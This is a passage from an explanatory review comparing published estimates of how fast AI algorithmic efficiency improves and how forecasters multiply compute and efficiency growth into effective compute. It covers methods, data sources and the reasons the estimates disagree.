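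The time term also makes estimated progress steady, although the field may have advanced in jumps. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer, they estimated that the architecture was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (95% interval 3.3–45.7×), or nearly two years of average progress. Extending the average rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000×, but they note that no comparison in their data shows a gain that large.

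### Lines through the cheapest models

A simpler method does not use a scaling law. An analyst chooses a level of capability, then finds the first model that reached it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The analyst plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope shows how fast the required compute has fallen. This method measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability.

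The best-known recent example is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. For each of several capability levels, he fitted a line to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median slope was a 16× reduction a year, while a weighted mean was 1.76 orders of magnitude, or nearly 60×.

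The mean depends on weights that Scher chose by judgement, and it is higher than the median because a few very steep lines pull it up. At one capability level the slope was 30,000× a year, which Epoch AI's review treats as an obviously dubious outlier. The median is less sensitive to such lines, so 16× is the safer summary of the data. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2–200×.

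Very steep slopes can arise when two models are close together in time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 had used around a fifth of the training compute. If r is the ratio of the two models' compute and t is the time between them in years, the implied yearly factor is:

g = r^(1/t) = 5^(1/(1/12)) = 5^12 ≈ 244 million

The same fivefold saving would give 25× a year if the releases had been six months apart, and 5× if they had been a year apart. The calculation assumes that the whole difference between the two companies arose in one month. More plausibly, OpenAI and xAI had been working in parallel with different methods and compute budgets, and most of the gap already existed when Grok 4 came out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the pair to warn against treating such comparisons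 as measures of algorithmic progress.

Errors in the compute estimates also matter more over short periods. If the estimated ratio between two models' compute is off by a factor of 9, the yearly factor is off by a factor of 9 when the models are a year apart, and by a factor of 81 when they are six months apart.

Ho and colleagues applied a version of the method in their 2025 paper, with ten overlapping bands of capability. They required at least three record-setting models in a band before fitting a line. The ten estimates were 2×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, 10×, 20×, 40×, 300× and 400× a year. Their median is 10×, but their geometric mean is 15× and their ordinary mean is 79×. The researchers considered the method quite unreliable and used it only to check their main result.

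### Separating compute from software with model families

For that main result, Ho and colleagues used models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Within such a family, any difference in capability should come from compute. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability S depends on its training compute C as follows:

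S = k × ln C + b

The slope k is the gain in S from more compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same S with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

Three families from Meta had enough data: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was:

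e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6×

Twelve models therefore determine how much of the progress in all the others is attributed to software. Using only the Llama 2 family gives an estimate of 4× a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1× to 50×. Compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less than the others, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to software. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. They are more suspicious of its result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

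Estimating k from every model with a compute figure gave 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1–6.5×) at the frontier of capability, and 3.5× (2.6–4.8×) among the models with the best algorithms and data for their date. Both estimates are probably too low, despite the second's narrow interval. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the gains from software to compute.

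A regression that includes both compute and release date gives 20× a year (7–40×). But compute and release date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Central estimates from the same research project therefore range from about 3× to 20× a year, depending mainly on the method used to estimate the benefit of extra compute.

### Working back from time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues derived an efficiency estimate from METR's time horizons, in an appendix to their paper on slower compute growth. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute through a power law. With growth rates in natural logarithms, this gives:

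growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

so that

growth of efficiency = (growth of horizon ÷ γ) − growth of training compute

The exponent γ is the percentage rise in the horizon when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the algorithms stay the same. Comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families gives an estimate of about 0.45.

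For example, a horizon that doubles every seven months has a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by γ = 0.454 gives 2.62. Subtracting ln 4 = 1.39, for compute that grows 4× a year, leaves 1.23 for algorithmic efficiency, or growth of 3.4× a year. If γ were 0.35, efficiency would grow about 7.5× a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 1.265, or 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×.

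Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is close to the 2024 result for language models, but the two estimates measure different things, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The 2024 estimate covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023 and measures how well models predict text, while the newer one includes some post-training and measures the length of tasks that models complete. The newer estimate is also based on only two model families, one of which is the Llama 3.1 family that gave an unusual result in the benchmark study, and Whitfill and colleagues urge caution about applying it more widely.

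### Removing hardware and competition from prices

Prices are public even when training compute is secret. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate how quickly it becomes cheaper to run a model of a given quality. It multiplies archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, because a reasoning model may be cheaper per token but use far more tokens. Earlier researchers used only prices per token and estimated declines of 10× to 1,000× a year.

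Their regression was:

ln(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ × t

Here, s is the share of the benchmark a model gets right, and t is time in years. The middle term holds performance constant, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. For models that offered the best combination of price and performance, the price fell by 5–10× a year. The largest sample had 138 prices for 93 models and was for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The sample for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had only 21 prices for 19 models.

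Some of the fall in prices came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year that they attribute to better algorithms and data.

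The single figure of 3× is an average over very different rates. Before any adjustment for hardware, the price of models in the highest GPQA Diamond band fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× in the lowest. Models that did not offer the best value for their performance also improved more slowly, by almost a factor of 2.

Unlike the other estimates, which concern training, this result concerns running a model. A smaller model that performs equally well takes less compute to run and usually less to train. If developers enlarge the model and its training data in the same proportion, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a model a third of the size would need a ninth of the compute. But developers do not always keep that proportion. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the smallest version took far more training compute than the rule suggests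 for its size. A threefold reduction in model size therefore does not by itself imply either a 3× or a 9× gain in training efficiency.

### The estimates side by side

| Source and method | Data | What it covers | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, retraining | 2012–2019 | Full training, image classifiers | 1.7× | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), scaling law | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | about 3× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× (95%) |
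| MIRI, lines through the cheapest models | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around a judgement of 20×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), model families | to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Same paper, direct observation | to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2–400× (range) |
| Same paper, regression with date | to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
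| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons | 2019–2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | 2024–2025 | Running finished models | about 3× | — |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, judgement | February 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

"Mostly pretraining" means that a model's score reflects some post-training, but the available compute figures mainly cover pretraining.

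Ho's 10× is a personal best guess, which he says could change from day to day. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks growth of several times a year is likely, because different approaches support this. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much training compute but does much worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After accounting for how much compute improves MMLU scores, he estimates a gain of roughly 2–5× a year.

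Averaging these estimates would not cancel their errors, because several use the same compute database and two depend on Llama 3.1. The estimates also measure different things.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress concerns a capability that already exists, while frontier progress is the extra capability that better software gives to the largest training runs. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute, and companies have little reason to test this at full scale.

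Catching up can be faster because developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger, leading one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capability of the original BERT language model with 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual method counts only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But a developer with only that much compute could not have produced the small model without the large one. Distillation alone also does not give the leading company a model more capable than its largest.

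The difference between catch-up and frontier progress matters when choosing A(t) in the formula for effective compute. A forecast of how soon smaller companies can match today's best models should use catch-up progress, for which Scher's 16× estimate is relevant despite its uncertainty. A forecast of what the largest training runs will achieve should use frontier progress. The 6× estimate from model families is closer to frontier progress because it follows models at the frontier of capability and excludes known distilled models. But including distilled models lowered that estimate only to about 5×, so distillation does not explain the whole gap between 6× and 16×.

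### Other reasons the estimates disagree

Missing compute data especially affects the lines method. If the first model to reach some level of capability is efficient but closed, and nobody can estimate its compute, the line will start with a later model that may have used much more. The drop in compute from that model to the next efficient one will then look like rapid progress.

When a developer spends heavily on post-training, the model's score rises but most of the extra compute is missing from the data, so an analyst will mistake some of that spending for efficiency. The estimate also depends on whether the period studied includes the arrival of reasoning models, and on how long that period is. Epoch AI's review cites a gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. Spread over one year, that gain alone would multiply the estimated annual growth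 factor by 10, but spread over three years it would multiply it by only about 2.2. Scher's data include the arrival of reasoning models, while the 2024 study's data end before it.

Reasoning models also need more computation for each answer, which estimates of training efficiency leave out. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast. Some of the computation apparently saved in training is therefore done later, when people use the model.

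Training aimed at benchmarks could also exaggerate progress if it raises scores faster than usefulness. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers report with their scores on benchmarks that those developers do not report. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using their average k, 0.12 units is equivalent to about a doubling of training compute. If this advantage had all built up in one year, it would cut the 6× estimate for that year to about 3×, though the effect over several years would be much smaller. The test cannot detect narrow training that raises scores on both groups without helping in practical work.

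Whitfill raises a more serious objection to models, such as the one in the 2024 study, in which software quality depends only on the date. These models assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software, the models attribute some of the software's effect to compute and underestimate the efficiency gain. If laboratories with less compute have better software, perhaps because they need to use their compute more efficiently, the models overestimate the gain.

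Ho accepts the criticism and calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", because progress might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated. If that means the doubling time is nine times as long, it rises from 8.4 months to more than six years, and growth falls from 2.7× to about 1.1× a year.

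## Testing whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Writing algorithmic efficiency as A(t) assumes that it depends only on the date. If so, an innovation that cuts the compute needed for a small training run by two-thirds should do the same for a run a million times larger. As Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter, most statistical estimates rely on this assumption, and analysts who fit lines through the most compute-efficient models have too little data to test it.

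### Parallel and diverging curves

On logarithmic axes, the reducible part of a language model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as training compute rises. A better method reaches the same loss with less compute, so its line lies to the left of the old one. If the lines are parallel, the method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. If the new line is steeper, that proportion grows with the size of the run, so the gain depends on scale and has no single value.

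Suppose each method follows

L − L₀ = a × C^(−α)

where L₀ is again the part of the loss L that no model can remove, and a and α are constants that differ between methods. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the old method needs to match a new model trained with C:

gain = C_old ÷ C ∝ C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If α_new is larger, the gain rises whenever developers use more compute, even without further inventions.

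### What small changes add up to

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training small language models. They wanted to know which innovations could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 scaling-law study implies.

The tests began with ablations, which measure how much more compute a modern model needs when one of its components is replaced with an older version. The model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, to before the attention calculation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

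Even these modest gains do not multiply, so combining the results of separate ablations overstates progress. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes gives a predicted saving of a factor of 3.43, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. Their explanation is that the parts of a modern model suit each other, so an old part does worse in a new model than it did among other old parts.

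Together, the innovations tested improved efficiency by less than 10×. Estimates from the literature for other innovations, including up to 2× for mixture-of-experts models, gave a further combined gain of less than 10×. The total for small models is therefore under 100×, compared with the 22,000× gain to be explained.

### Two changes that matter more in larger runs

Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which processed text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

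The fitted curves were:

- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Dividing the exponents gives 0.093/0.067 = 1.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, which suggests that the later innovations shifted the curve without changing its slope much.

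The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that favored enlarging the model much faster than the dataset as compute grows. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the published formulas, without new training runs, that following the older law makes little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but wastes nearly nine-tenths of the compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs.

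The total efficiency gain over an LSTM is 21,400× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the paper takes as the compute frontier of 2025. Switching to Transformers accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10×, leaving only about 2.5× for everything else. For 2012 to 2023, the total is 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, which is about a third of the 22,000× the paper tries to explain. The paper suggests that data selection, better tokenizers or many small innovations could make up the rest.

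The 2.23× figure is an average along a frontier on which training compute grew every year, although Ho quotes it as a rate at 10²³ FLOP. It therefore does not apply to a developer whose training runs stay the same size.

### What remains when compute stays fixed

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train the same type of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays 2× better than ordinary Transformers throughout. Because the type of model never changes, the whole 63 per cent comes from scaling, and the rate would fall to zero if compute stopped growing.

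A measured growth factor for A likewise reflects partly new methods and partly larger runs that make better use of old ones. A forecaster who assumes slower compute growth but leaves A(t) unchanged therefore overestimates efficiency. Larger runs may also have helped researchers find new methods, since an innovation whose advantage grows with compute is easier to notice in a big experiment.

The research organisation Forethought reports in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that the 21,400-fold gain would have been only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought spreads this smaller gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling time of about 13 months, or 1.9× a year. Hans Gundlach, first author on the experiments, spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which can happen only once,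 so both rates are probably too high as forecasts for a world with fixed compute.

Gundlach later checked the rate against the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition in which programmers try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The data and the size of the model stay the same, and every record comes with its code and training curves. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), he estimates that efficiency at this scale improved about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6× a year. Almost all the gain came from using fewer operations, and faster software added only about 10 per cent over the life of the competition.

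This is very close to the 1.58× from the experiments, but Gundlach calls the match "suspiciously close". For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun implies 6.77×. He thinks some speedrun tricks don't work in larger models and that his experiments probably missed some innovations. The speedrun gains were slightly larger in smaller models, the opposite of what he found for the Transformer.

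### Gains that shrink with scale

Efficiency gains can also get smaller as models grow. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They tested several on two small versions of GPT-2. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

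| Change | Their classification | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

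Sparse attention and multi-query attention both simplify how a model relates tokens to each other. They hurt the smaller model but did little harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had expected. However, the combined gain from the advances they call independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, little of the gain would be left in a frontier model.

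Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. In the larger model, both attention changes reached a lower loss than the baseline. Under the paper's definition, that should give a gain above 1, not the 0.93× and 0.96× in the table. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the pattern in the attention results.

The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is more useful because it suggests that Gundlach and colleagues, who assumed a constant 2× gain, underestimated scale dependence. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

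### How far the results can be extended

Ho's main objection to the LSTM comparison is that it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude. The Transformer runs stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, but the headline gains are for 10²³ FLOP. The extrapolation for LSTMs is even longer, because the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 2 × 10²³. That is more than any training run in Epoch AI's database, so nobody is likely to train an LSTM at that scale to test the prediction.

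Small errors in the slopes therefore change the estimated total gain a great deal. In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent while holding the curve to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their central estimate for 2023 in this analysis was 3,360×, about half the headline figure, and the totals ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Over eleven years, that is about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain throughout that range.

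The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that researchers long thought one simple optimiser was much worse than its rivals for training Transformers, until someone found the right settings for it.

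The experiments don't cover post-training. They measure how well models predict text, and the study period ends before reasoning models arrived. Forethought expects gains from reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model learns from rewarded attempts only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models rarely do. But no one has measured how the efficiency gain from this training changes with compute.

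Ho also points out that scale dependence explains recent progress poorly. AI capabilities improved considerably in the year before his February 2026 review, although training compute grew little. GPT-5, for instance, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If most progress came from old innovations becoming more effective in larger training runs, progress should have slowed. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation, though post-training methods could also have contributed.

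### Better data as a rival explanation

Ho doubts that changes in model design could justify the fastest estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, which is his best guess, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not that different.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement comes from training data. Developers used to train on barely edited web pages. They now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write more, and use existing models to generate examples for the tasks they care about. Ho adds that the data-labelling company Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Spending on that scale suggests that the companies expect better data to improve their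 models, but it doesn't show how much the data actually improves them.

Distillation also inflates measured training efficiency. Byrnes thinks it explains most of the 3× annual fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality, because the small models that developers distil from the best models improve as the best models do. Ho is less sure that distillation can account for the measured gains in training efficiency, because studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress.

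Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

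6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster software) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose the factors to fit the total and says he has no experience training language models, so the calculation shows only that his account is possible.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, reports a direct test. Researchers took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data had improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. When both changed together, efficiency grew 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44×, so, as with the ablation results, the combined gain isn't simply the product of the separate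 ones.

Gundlach interprets the history of GPT-2 differently. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark using under 30 billion tokens, while he says OpenAI used roughly 100 billion. But OpenAI trained on the same text about ten times. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently on text of the same quality if it had used a larger dataset without repetition. He suspects that better text quality alone improved efficiency by 2–4×.

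Which explanation fits better also depends on what the efficiency estimate measures. Byrnes expects carefully chosen data to improve benchmark scores and practical performance more than it improves general text prediction. The 2024 estimate of about 3× a year used text prediction, as did the LSTM experiments, so scale dependence plausibly explains much of that estimate. The higher estimates of 6× to 16× a year used benchmarks, where better data and distillation probably contribute more.

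Better data could continue to bring progress without larger training runs, but its effect may also depend on scale. Forethought cites evidence that filtering data helps small models but eventually harms large ones. According to the paper on the 2026 experiment, this is because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. The experiment's 12-fold gain comes from runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest known training runs use tens of millions of times as much compute.

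## Multiplying the factors into one number

If training compute grows by a factor of g_C a year and algorithmic efficiency by g_A, effective compute grows by

g_E = g_C × g_A

Growth factors can be combined by adding their orders of magnitude (OOMs). If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3× a year, the combined growth is 15× a year, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs a year.

Forecasters who multiply such factors have published yearly growth rates from 10× to 75×. They disagree less than this range suggests, because some of the rates describe the largest training run, while others describe all the world's AI chips or the number of AI systems that could be at work.

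### Four published products

Hernandez and Brown's calculation from 2020 covers six years instead of one:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

The comparison is with 2012 models scaled up with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Spread evenly over six years, the increase is 14× a year, the product of 8.2× from compute and 1.7× from efficiency.

Leopold Aschenbrenner did the same sum in orders of magnitude in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He puts the growth of training compute at about 0.5 OOM a year and that of algorithmic efficiency at about the same, which makes 1 OOM, or 10×. He then applies the method to two four-year periods:

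| Period | Compute | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.5–4 OOM | 1–2 OOM | 4.5–6 OOM |
| GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | 2–3 OOM | 1–3 OOM | 3–6 OOM |

His best guess for the second period is about 5 OOM, although his yearly rates would give only 4. He expects about 2 OOM from efficiency. That leaves 3 for compute, which he calls plausible but less likely than 2. Quoting his forecast as "10× a year" understates it, since 5 OOM in four years is nearly 18× a year.

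Aschenbrenner's total leaves out what he calls "unhobbling", which covers ways of getting more out of an existing model, such as letting it use tools or work through a problem step by step. On mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute. Human raters liked one small model trained on human feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger without that training. Aschenbrenner thinks the gains from unhobbling are roughly as large as those from compute or efficiency, but finds them hard to put on the same scale. They do seem hard to compare, because the equivalent increase in compute depends on the task.

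MacAskill and Moorhouse do put these gains on the same scale in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They multiply 4.5× for training compute by 3× for efficiency. The product is 13.5×, which they report as "over 10×". They then multiply by another 3× for post-training enhancements, which gives 40.5×, reported as more than 30×.

They also calculate a separate growth rate for "AI research effort", meaning the research work that all running AI systems could do together. They estimate that the efficiency of running a model of fixed ability grows 10× a year and that the compute available for running models grows 2.5×:

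10 × 2.5 = 25

If developers used all the growth to run more copies of equally capable models, they could run 25 times as many each year. Multiplying by the 3× for post-training raises this to 75 times as many.

The calculation by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind starts from money. Each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power as a year earlier, investment in hardware grows 2.5×, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×:

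1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10× and call it a conservative estimate. The product describes the effective size of the whole stock of AI hardware, counting better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

| Source | Calculation | Growth a year | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 300,000 × 25 over six years | 14× | Effective compute of the largest experiments, 2012–2018 |
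| Aschenbrenner | 0.5 + 0.5 OOM | 10× | Effective compute of the leading base models |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 4.5 × 3 | "over 10×" | Effective compute of the largest training runs |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 4.5 × 3 × 3 | "more than 30×" | The same, with post-training |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 × 2.5 | 25× | Number of equally capable AI systems that could run at once |
| Genewein and colleagues | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 10× | Effective compute of all AI hardware |

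The two results of 10× agree only by coincidence. Effective compute grows at the same rate for the largest training run and the whole stock of hardware only if the run keeps the same share of that stock and both gain equally from better algorithms. Epoch AI's dashboard gives growth of 5× for training compute and 2.5× for newly sold chips. With efficiency growth of 3× in both cases, effective compute grows 15× and 7.5×, respectively.

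Genewein and colleagues place their 10× at the lower end of published estimates and cite MacAskill and Moorhouse for a higher overall rate. But the 30× figure includes post-training and the 25× figure counts running copies, so neither measures the same quantity as the 10×.

### Conditions for multiplying

A forecaster can multiply growth factors if they cover the same period, describe the same object, and do not count any source of growth twice. To change one factor without adjusting the others, the forecaster also needs the factors to be independent.

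Hernandez and Brown had measured a 44-fold efficiency gain by 2019, but their compute series ended in 2018, so they multiplied by the 25-fold gain that ShuffleNet, an image classifier, had achieved by then. Using the 44-fold gain would have made the product 13 million instead of 7.5 million.

The 3× for post-training is much harder to match to a period. MacAskill and Moorhouse took it from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in the version of October 2024. A footnote there estimates how quickly frontier models progressed between 2018 and early 2024:

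4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = 35

Anthropic cites Epoch AI for growth in compute (4.2×) and algorithmic efficiency (2.8×), but describes the 3× for post-training only as an "informal estimate". Epoch AI's newsletter notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for this estimate and says it was probably not meant to be taken seriously.

At 3× a year, post-training alone would give a gain of about 730-fold over six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same rate only to the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which gives about 20-fold. Their shorter period is easier to defend, because nearly all the techniques in the survey they cite date from 2022 and 2023. There is little evidence that post-training improved nearly this fast in 2018 or 2019.

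The informal number also affected one of Anthropic's thresholds for stronger safeguards, which was AI that could fit two years of average progress into one. The company calculated this as 35², or roughly 1,000×. Without the factor for post-training, the same rule would have given (4.2 × 2.8)², or about 140×. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic treats the two kinds of progress separately, planning a new round of comprehensive testing after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements.

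Average rates can also fit a particular pair of models badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that four years of efficiency growth at 3× a year would have contributed a factor of about 80 between GPT-2 and GPT-4. They reduce this to between 5 and 50 because GPT-3 apparently used few new algorithms, and because GPT-4 reportedly finished training seven months before its release and so could not have benefited from later inventions.

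### Mismatched objects

Hernandez and Brown's product meets the second condition least well. The 25-fold gain comes from image classifiers that matched AlexNet with a small fraction of its compute. Hernandez and Brown apply it to the largest experiments of 2018, which used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012 and included systems for playing games. If efficiency gains depend on scale, a gain measured in small runs may not hold for much larger ones.

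Hernandez and Brown recognise the problem but think 25-fold is probably too low. They point to the faster gains in translation and to new abilities, which their method misses and which they think might add 100-fold or more. These are reasonable arguments that the true number is higher, but they don't establish how much higher.

Of the four publications' results, MacAskill and Moorhouse's 4.5 × 3 comes closest to meeting the conditions. Both factors concern training and cover roughly the same years. But the compute factor is the midpoint of the 4–5× range that Epoch AI found for models of all kinds, while the efficiency factor comes only from language models. Anyone who wants a rate for language models alone could use 5 × 3 = 15 instead.

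In the DeepMind calculation, the mismatch is between training and running models. The world's AI chips do both, but the 3× factor mainly reflects training efficiency. Genewein and colleagues cite a similar 3× for running open-weight models, so using separate factors would change the result little. They also multiply that second figure by 1.5 to get 4.5, and conclude that the compute cost of a fixed task falls by at least 4× a year. This calculation leaves out investment because spending more on chips does not make a given task cheaper.

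Multiplying their two hardware factors, 1.5 and 2.5, gives growth of 3.75× a year in physical compute, close to the 4× a year they quote for the largest training runs. The factors still need careful labelling, because training runs have also grown by running for longer, as Epoch AI notes, and a longer run does not add chips to the world's supply.

In the DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, 2.5× is the annual growth of investment over the past decade, while on Epoch AI's dashboard it is the annual growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. The dashboard figure already includes improvements in chips, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count hardware progress twice. Dividing it by 1.49×, the dashboard's figure for annual growth in performance per dollar, implies that spending on AI chips has recently grown about 1.7× a year, well below the report's 2.5×.

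### Gains that appear twice

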